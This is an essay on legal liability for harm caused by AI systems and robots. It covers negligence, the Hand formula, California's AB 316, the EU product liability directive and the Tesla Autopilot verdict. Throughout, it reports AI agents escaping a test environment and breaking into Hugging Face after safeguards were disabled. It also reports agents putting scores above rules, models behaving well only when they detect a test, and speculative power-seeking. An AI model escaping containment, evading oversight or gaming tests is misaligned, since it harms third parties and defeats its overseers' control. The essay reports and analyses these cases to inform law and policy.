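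Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

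If limited capability is the main protection, the risk will rise as models improve unless safeguards improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review published in November with access to much more private data, again found the catastrophic risk low for the models of mid-July. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. Such AI could help build more capable successors, which would weaken the protection that Jurkovic and colleagues relied on.

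### Whether robot bodies matter

None of these assessments predicts an army of robots, and one seems unlikely. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, but most are arms fixed in place. Makers sold about 200,000 mobile and other service robots for professional use that year, roughly half of them for moving goods. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. A humanoid typically runs for a few hours on a charge and depends on people for spare parts. If every humanoid robot attacked tomorrow, soldiers and police could probably stop them within a day, partly by cutting off the electricity.

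AI is also relatively weak in this area. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still struggle to reason about physical space, and the UN panel says much the same about interacting with physical systems.

Shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 were several times those of 2024. More importantly, a catastrophe does not need humanoids. An AI agent could act through existing machines, such as cars, pumps and power stations, or get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them. Force is also less useful against a machine that people depend on. Soldiers can destroy a rogue robot dog, but bombing the control system of a city's water supply would cut off the water.

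An attack can also be deadly even if it fails. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that an AI system could be very good at hacking but poor at judging whether its larger plan makes sense, so it might take dangerous steps towards gaining power with no realistic chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger of a well-planned takeover. The argument is speculative, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale, since their attack could not have improved their scores.

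Having a physical body probably matters most in smaller accidents, such as when a robot crushes a warehouse worker, which a chatbot could not do. As the possible harm grows, what the AI system controls matters more than whether it has a body.

### Whether the machines would want to

Many researchers doubt that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people seek power because evolution gave them a drive to survive and dominate, and that intelligent machines would have no such drive unless someone built it in. Opinion varies widely, but when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

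Current systems give the doubters some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thought most language models were already "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Zador and LeCun's argument is incomplete, though, because training can produce unwanted goals by accident. OpenAI, for example, unintentionally built agents that prioritized a score over the rules.

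Good behaviour most of the time may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A model that misbehaves once in a million tasks will misbehave about a thousand times in a billion. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), RohanS is about 90 per cent confident that today's systems nearly always try to reasonably balance what developers and users intend. Even if that stays true, RohanS puts the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent because of the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed in the same exchange, and tentatively attributed most of the risk to systems that consistently have large unintended goals.

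Other critics think the whole discussion has the wrong focus. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls talk of rogue agents an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who develop it. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, describe the Hugging Face incident as a failure of corporate oversight and argue that the panel's brief pushes aside "tried-and-tested corporate liability" in favour of abstract risks.

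They have a point about that incident, in which OpenAI missed several warnings. The panel said in its own press release that the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was overlooked. But finding a company at fault does not limit the size of the harm. A careless company and a misaligned agent can cause a disaster together, and liability that works for a break-in may not work for harm a million times larger.

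A catastrophe could also happen without a revolt or an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, and companies that refuse to replace their staff lose out to those that do. Humanity could permanently lose its influence through many small decisions, most of them perhaps lawful. If so, the second premise is true for reasons that have little to do with robots turning on anyone.

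### What a court would face

In November 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. A much larger disaster would raise different problems for the courts.

Cases with many victims are difficult, but courts have some experience with them. In a class action, a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. This might suit a fleet-wide failure quite well, because a single software fault would have caused every injury. The victims would know whom to sue, although the maker might be unable to pay a million people.

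Liability is harder to prove when the cause of each injury is unclear. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, where total deaths rose by 28 per cent while the power was out. On those figures, the chance that the blackout caused any particular death was about 28 in 128, or 22 per cent. A civil claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Without further evidence about how their relative died, every family would lose, even though the blackout killed people.

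AI agents could make proof even harder. Agents from several companies, operating in different countries, might contribute to the same failure. The UN panel warns that agents can do harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", and it wants liability rules to consider who had operational control. Such rules would still not help much with gradual disempowerment, because there may be no single event to sue over.

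Civil liability makes a maker pay only for harm that someone can claim for. In principle, a maker whose robots injured a million people would owe all of them compensation, but if its AI system killed everyone, it would owe nothing because no claimants would be left. The maker's staff would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful apart from legal liability.

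## Negligence and what makers should have foreseen

Someone injured by a machine would often sue for negligence first, because it covers almost any careless act. The claimant has to prove four things: that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a sort the law compensates, such as an injury or broken property. Proving causation usually means showing that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that harm of that kind was foreseeable.

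To prove negligence, the claimant has to show that a person or company was careless in building, testing, releasing or supervising the machine, but not that the machine itself was careless.

### The delivery robot in Arizona

A lawsuit reported in July 2026 is a fairly ordinary example. Trudy Perez, then 73, was working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University in September 2023 when a delivery robot run by Starship Technologies crossed in front of her. *Robot delivery gone wrong* (FOX 10 Phoenix, 2026), which is based on court records, reports her allegation that the robot suddenly reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down. *Can You Believe It?* (Carey, 2026) adds that, according to the police account, the robot then reversed again and hit her while she was on the ground.

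Perez should have little trouble proving duty and foreseeability, since anyone who sends robots among pedestrians can expect someone to walk behind one. Breach is less clear. Arizona requires a human agent to monitor each delivery robot and be able to take control, so Perez is suing an unnamed remote operator as well as Starship. She alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship would probably have to pay in either case, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. She has also brought a product liability claim.

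Starship's defence mostly disputes causation, blaming Perez's own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the police officer recorded a cut on Perez's arm, while the lawsuit alleges that she was later found to have a fractured spine. The case may therefore depend more on medical records and video from the robot than on how its software works.

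### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a maker instructs its robot never to reverse near people, but the robot learns to do so anyway because it saves time. The instruction shows that the maker took some care and foresaw the danger, so the dispute would be about whether an instruction was enough. Perhaps a reasonable maker would have added a rear sensor that stops the wheels regardless of the software's commands.

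The American judge Learned Hand put this kind of question into algebra in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with nobody on board, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

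B < P × L.

In this example with invented numbers, a company wants to test AI agents in a closed environment, and the chance of an escape is 1 in 1,000. Monitoring the test around the clock would cost €200,000 and would always catch an escape in time. If escaped agents could do €10 million of damage, the expected loss (P × L) is €10,000, which is less than the cost of monitoring, so the company may reasonably do without it. If the agents could reach a hospital network and do €1 billion of damage, the expected loss is €1 million, so the company should monitor the test.

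| Value of P × L | P = 1 in 100,000 | P = 1 in 1,000 | P = 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = €10 million | €100 | €10,000 | €100,000 |
| L = €1 billion | €10,000 | €1 million (due) | €10 million (due) |

P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm, so monitoring that would catch only half of all escapes is worth half as much as monitoring that would catch them all.

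Nobody knows P for a new kind of AI agent, but a court can still calculate a threshold for it. Monitoring is required if P is greater than B ÷ L, which is 1 in 50 for the smaller loss and 1 in 5,000 for the larger one. The court doesn't need an exact probability if all the plausible estimates lie on the same side of the threshold.

Experts may well disagree about whether the probability of harm (P) is high enough to require monitoring. For the €1 billion loss (L), suppose the court thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that P is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. If P were the more likely figure, the company would not have to monitor. But the weighted average of the two is about 1 in 1,000, which makes P × L about €1 million, five times the cost of monitoring. A company that acts only on its best guess can therefore be negligent, because most of the expected loss comes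 from the possibility that the guess is wrong.

The formula is of little use when L is the death of everyone. The probability above which a precaution is required is then so low that nobody can tell whether P exceeds it, and almost any precaution seems to be required, including not building the machine. This is a serious argument for caution, but it applies almost as strongly to a far-fetched danger as to a real one. Courts rarely do this arithmetic anyway. They usually ask a jury what a reasonable person would have done, and jurors who have never seen such an accident have little basis for an answer.

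### The responsibility gap

The formula also assumes that the maker can anticipate particular accidents. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that makers of learning machines often cannot. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about it to control what it does. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so its maker can no longer predict that behaviour, even in principle. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame the maker and that there is nobody else to blame, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that the traditional idea of responsibility cannot fill.

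*The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) divides the problem into unpredictability, as in Matthias, and the fact that an AI agent can cause harm by itself without being anyone the law can hold liable. A hammer's manufacturer can blame the person who used it as a weapon, but when an AI agent does harm that nobody directed, there may be no such person to blame.

Asaro says unpredictability is "not an insurmountable problem" because the law could hold liable whoever introduced it. A maker that releases a learning machine can also foresee that the machine will sometimes do things nobody planned, even if the maker cannot foresee what they will be.

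A defendant can be liable in negligence for a foreseeable kind of harm even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and it exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed the claim because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

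A similar argument applies to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting racist messages. Rachum-Twaig writes in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* that Microsoft was surprised. The company presumably could not have predicted any particular post, but it isn't hard to foresee that a program that learns to talk from strangers on the internet will pick up abuse.

If "something unforeseen" counted as a foreseeable kind of harm, however, makers would be liable for everything their machines did, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. The kind of harm has to be specific enough to tell a reasonable maker what to guard against. For Tay, "abusive posts" is specific enough, since a filter is an obvious precaution. "Some kind of damage, somewhere" may be too vague to help the maker of a household robot.

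So the gap in negligence is real but much smaller than Matthias thought. It covers only the kinds of harm that no reasonable maker would have expected, and it shrinks after each incident because later makers know what happened. A negligence verdict is also a milder judgment than the moral blame that concerned Matthias. The court orders a company to pay because it fell below a standard, which a company can do without having known what would happen.

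### Precautions against the unforeseen

Some precautions help even against dangers the maker did not foresee. An off switch is useful whether a robot is about to hit a child or flood a kitchen. Rachum-Twaig, an Israeli legal scholar, bases a proposal on this idea. It covers AI systems, with or without bodies, whose designers cannot foresee or explain their behaviour. He thinks ordinary negligence law works badly in these cases because courts will struggle to set the right level of care while the technology keeps changing.

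He proposes that the law name certain precautions in advance, possibly a duty to monitor the machine, a built-in emergency brake, and continuing support with software patches. A maker that neglected them would be presumed negligent, so a claimant would not have to prove that the maker should have foreseen the particular harm. If the maker had taken them, the claimant would have to prove negligence in the usual way, and the maker would be immune from some other claims, such as product liability. Ordinary law would still govern machines that behave predictably.

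A list of precautions would make cases easier for courts to decide, and makers would know what to do before they release anything. It suits malfunctions better than revolts, because a machine that revolts could disable a safeguard such as an emergency brake. The list can also become outdated. But a claimant could still try to prove negligence against a maker that had taken every listed precaution, so a company that ignored a specific warning would not necessarily escape liability.

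### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the second part of Asaro's problem but little of the first. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a claimant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Almost nobody had tried that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had won with it. Its one example came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 812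 Canadian dollars.

TechNet, a technology trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about what an AI system had done, even evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. The legislature then added a subsection that lets a defendant use any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The defendant can also show that someone else was partly at fault.

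A maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that its agent, rather than the maker, caused the harm. It can still argue that no reasonable maker would have expected an agent to do such a thing, a similar argument that could also defeat the claim. The claimant must also still prove all four elements of negligence. Zaharoff (2026), a lawyer's survey of California's many new AI laws, predicts that courts will have to determine how far those laws reach.

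### A negligence claim over the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is a good test of these rules because OpenAI both made and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The case therefore lacks the gap Asaro described, in which everyone can blame someone else.

Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, and it would not need a contract with OpenAI to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Under California's Civil Code, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care in managing their property. A company that tests how well agents can break into computers endangers other people's computers if the agents get out.

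Hugging Face would have plenty of evidence to argue that OpenAI breached its duty of care. OpenAI had switched off safeguards including classifiers, programs that block high-risk hacking, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. That decision is defensible on its own, given the purpose of the test, but it made every other barrier more important. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of states stressed that the test environment was meant to be isolated but was not.

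*OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains how the agents got out of the test environment. Its one connection to the outside was an internal service for downloading software packages, and the agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI could argue that overlooking an undiscovered flaw is not negligent. That defence is weaker because the test measured how well agents exploit flaws, so the company should have expected them to look for flaws in the environment itself.

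Hand's formula also supports finding a breach. OpenAI had already built a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, so the burden was only the cost of running it on these tests. The probability of an escape could not have seemed tiny after agents reached the internet in May.

Foreseeability may be the most disputed point. Soon after the escape became public, eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* described it as something the developers had not anticipated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Later evidence favours the complaint, because OpenAI's staff had warnings in May and June.

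The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. This number proves less than it seems to, because what matters is what OpenAI knew or should have known before the attack, and it discovered some incidents, such as the Medicare breach in Australia, only afterwards.

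OpenAI answered California's lawsuit by saying that it was being singled out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). This could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. Showing that it was as careful as its rivals might help OpenAI, but would not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none, because he reasoned that a whole industry can be careless.

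Causation looks provable, because OpenAI thinks its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm in time. The company could reply that the version it had in July might have done worse, and that Hugging Face's security flaws let the agents in. Those flaws would probably reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

Damage is the hardest element of negligence to prove, and it gets the least attention. Hugging Face seems to have lost mainly staff time and the secrecy of some data and code. Courts are reluctant to award negligence damages for financial loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. For this reason, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover the income they lost when the leak drove their customers away. Hugging Face could argue that tampering with a server is damage to property, but it might still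 recover little even if it proved every other element.

### Who has sued

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said it would not take legal action "at this time", eNCA reported. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

On 29 September, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer "knowingly and without permission", and relies on the new ban on blaming the machine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI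 lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

Neither suit rests on negligence. The state probably avoided it because it can seek penalties without proving what Hugging Face lost, which would be the weakest part of a negligence claim. LASST must show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and the ban on blaming AI agents does not show that OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. The ban also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may argue that it does not help a claimant whose computers were not hacked.

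Even if both suits fail, the next company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen such a breach, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

### How jurors divide the blame

In the United States, a jury often decides who was at fault and by how much, and jurors may blame a machine even if no defendant asks them to. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes when the law does not let jurors assign it to the machine.

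Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories in which generative AI played a part in an accidental harm, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or a loss of data. They first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the user, the company that had deployed the AI system, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

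In the first round, 36 per cent of the participants gave the AI system some of the blame. In between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI system, some of the blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company. The range is wide because the result depends on the method of calculation.

A victim can lose a lot of money if part of the AI system's share of fault is reassigned to them. Suppose a juror thinks that a victim with a $100,000 loss is 35 per cent at fault, the company 25 per cent and the AI system 40 per cent. If the company takes on the system's whole share, the victim recovers $65,000. If half of that share goes to the victim instead, the victim is 55 per cent at fault and recovers only $45,000. Some states bar recovery by a victim who bears half the fault or more, so this victim would get nothing there.

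In a third round, participants learned some of these rules and saw on a live calculator what their percentages would mean in dollars. Learning the rules rarely changed how they divided the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all the compensation they are due from any defendant who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but victims would still lose compensation for any blame that jurors shifted to them.

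The study probably overstates the problem for someone like Perez. The researchers made the victim partly to blame in their stories because they wanted cases near the legal cut-offs, and real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other before they decide. But California's law would not prevent what the study found. It stops a defendant from blaming the machine but does not govern how jurors assign blame once the machine is out of the case.

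## Product liability when a robot learns after it is sold

In product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective rather than that the maker was negligent, so a maker that took every care may still have to pay. This helps claimants when nobody can say which engineer made which mistake. But lawyers developed the idea of a defective product for goods such as kettles, which stay roughly the same after they leave the factory, while some robots change as they learn.

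### What makes a product defective

A product can be defective because it departs from its maker's plans, as when a robot's arm has a crack. Design defects are harder to judge because the product matches those plans, so a court needs another standard of safety. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn people of a danger.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024), a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large may expect rather than what the victim expected. They must also allow for foreseeable lapses, such as a user losing concentration, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

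Suppose a household robot is gentle when it leaves the factory. Over eight months in one home, it learns that it finishes the washing-up sooner if it pushes past people, and one day it knocks over a grandmother. A court could say the defect is the habit of pushing, which arose long after the sale, or a design that lets the robot learn to push people, which was there from the start. That choice could decide the grandmother's claim under a law like the EU's previous directive, from 1985, which let a maker escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen after the product went into circulation.

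Learning also makes it harder to compare one robot with another. A court applying the new directive may treat a product as defective because another from the same production series has proved defective. That makes sense for a fleet such as Cruise's driverless cars, which all ran the same software. But Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, point out that two robots of the same type can behave differently if they learn in different places. If one robot pushes someone, the fact that another of the same type never has would prove little about whether the first is defective.

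Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of them researchers at the European Commission, doubted that learning after sale would be common in dangerous machines. They argued that regulators approve a particular version of a product and are unlikely to let it change its own behaviour afterwards in ways that affect safety. Even if that is right, the maker's updates can change a robot just as much.

### What the new directive covers

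The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a robot maker builds in a defective AI model from another company, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either company. For a robot made outside the EU, the importer is liable too. Free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that sells a robot containing it is liable for the software's defects.

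Information is not a product, so product liability does not cover it. It plainly does cover an AI agent that opens a valve and floods a house. If the agent persuades a person to open the valve, its maker could argue that information caused the damage, and it is hard to predict whether a court would accept that argument.

A directive requires member states to change their own law, and the deadline for this one is also 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Austria looks certain to miss it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. A directive does not normally let one private party sue another directly under it. Until Austria acts, someone injured there by a new robot may therefore have to rely on the old national rules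 or sue the Austrian state for being late. Courts must read the old rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

### Control after the sale

A maker can still defend itself by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A maker has control as long as it can send updates. Most AI-guided robots receive them, so the maker of the robot that learned to push could not avoid liability by showing that the pushing began in month eight.

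The European Parliament and Council also addressed learning in Recital 32, which states that a maker whose product can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to answering Matthias, who thought it unjust to blame makers for what a learning machine does, but it concerns who pays, not who is morally to blame. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Article 7, which is binding, only requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning along with all the other circumstances. A court might therefore find that a robot that learned from its owner to throw a ball, and then broke a window, was still as safe as anyone is entitled to expect.

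Learning can also extend the time for making a claim. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. If continuous learning substantially modifies the product, the ten years start again. Where no specific safety rule sets the threshold, a change is substantial only if it alters or increases the hazard and the maker did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. A maker that foresees more changes in that assessment may therefore be free of claims sooner.

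### Getting at the evidence

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the law should make these easier to prove where AI is involved, because even an expert with full access to a robot's records may be unable to explain its behaviour.

Under the directive, a claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover documents the maker must compile for the purpose, but the court must keep it proportionate and protect trade secrets. In some situations the court must also presume that part of the claimant's case is true unless the maker proves otherwise.

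| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The maker withholds evidence it has to disclose |
| The product was defective | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage |
| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The damage is typical of that defect |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that what is to be presumed is likely |

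The last row matters most for AI. The European Parliament and Council gave machine learning as an example of technology complex enough to justify the presumption. A claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is difficult. But the Parliament and Council did not define "likely". In countries whose courts normally require something close to certainty, the lower standard should help claimants a good deal. It may add little in Ireland, where a civil claimant usually needs only to show that a fact is more probable than not.

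### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the maker's own ignorance is no defense. If the maker can still update a robot after selling it, it may have to account for discoveries made since the sale.

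For a learning robot, the outcome again depends on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn to push people, but the design's lack of limits on such learning was a discoverable defect, because engineers have long known that a machine rewarded for speed may learn to go faster at the expense of other things.

The defence looks more useful to the maker of a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. The maker could argue that no available test would have exposed the problem. A claimant could answer that researchers had already published evidence of models detecting tests, so the tests were known to be unreliable. The outcome may depend on how specific the published warnings were.

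An expert group advising the Commission suggested in 2019 that this defence should not apply where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur. The directive keeps the defence, but member states that already hold makers liable for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules, may continue to do so. Others may remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. A state could do this for household robots that learn.

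### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the new product rules together with an AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The directive would have given claimants access to documents about high-risk AI systems, a category in the AI Act, the EU's main law regulating AI. It would also have created a presumption of causation. A claimant would generally have had to show fault, such as a failure to monitor an AI agent, and the court could then have presumed that the failure led to what the agent did. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (Narayanan and Potkewitz, 2024) describes the proposal a little more broadly, as sparing the claimant from proving the fault that caused the harm.

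Unlike the product rules, the proposal would have helped companies as well as individuals and covered careless users as well as makers. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, so someone injured by an AI system would still need a liability rule to get compensation.

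### The American tests and the Tesla verdict

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This test resembles Hand's formula, applied to the product instead of the maker's conduct. Some states use one test and some use both.

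The consumer-expectations and alternative-design tests both have weaknesses when the product is an AI system. Consumers may have no settled expectations of a new kind of robot, or may have got them from advertising. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a victim may find it impossible to prove an alternative design for a complex AI system. That is true if the victim has to redesign the neural network, but often a simpler proposal would be enough, such as a separate device that limits the robot's speed near people.

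In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury considered a crash involving a partly automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had misrepresented what it could do.

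In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish or deter. The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, and the first two awards together are Tesla's share of that. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement.

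The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla planned to appeal and cited a pre-trial agreement that it said capped punitive damages at three times compensation (Electrek, 2026). Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, the cap would limit punitive damages to about $128 million and reduce the total to roughly $170 million. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least apply that ratio, which they said Florida law required. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, according to a Chinese account of the brief, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

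Under the new EU rules, Tesla would owe the whole $129 million, because a maker's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party is also at fault. Tesla could then try to recover part of it from McGee. The directive provides only for compensation, so Tesla would not owe the additional $200 million. European victims are better protected when a driver cannot pay, but the maker would owe less overall.

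### Proposals in Congress

No federal law classifies AI systems as products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would do so and would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, but Congress has not passed it.

Most proposals from autumn 2026 take other approaches. A bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also drafted a duty of care for AI companies, which is closer to negligence. Their draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let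 Washington block unsafe models*), so it could remove protections as well as add them.

Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

### A school robot that hits a child

Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine a school that puts a robot in each class to help autistic children with their social skills. The robot is 1.3 metres tall, has arms for gesturing, and adapts to the children it works with. In one version, an autistic child does something unexpected, and the robot hits the child and breaks the child's glasses. The robot may have done this because it had spent a long time with children who behaved differently and had adapted to them.

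The family's expert could check whether the robot's records list the child as a detected object, but other explanations, such as poor supervision, would still be difficult to rule out. Fernández Llorca and colleagues feared that a court might also treat the robot's behaviour as unforeseeable, because it depended on the particular children and classroom.

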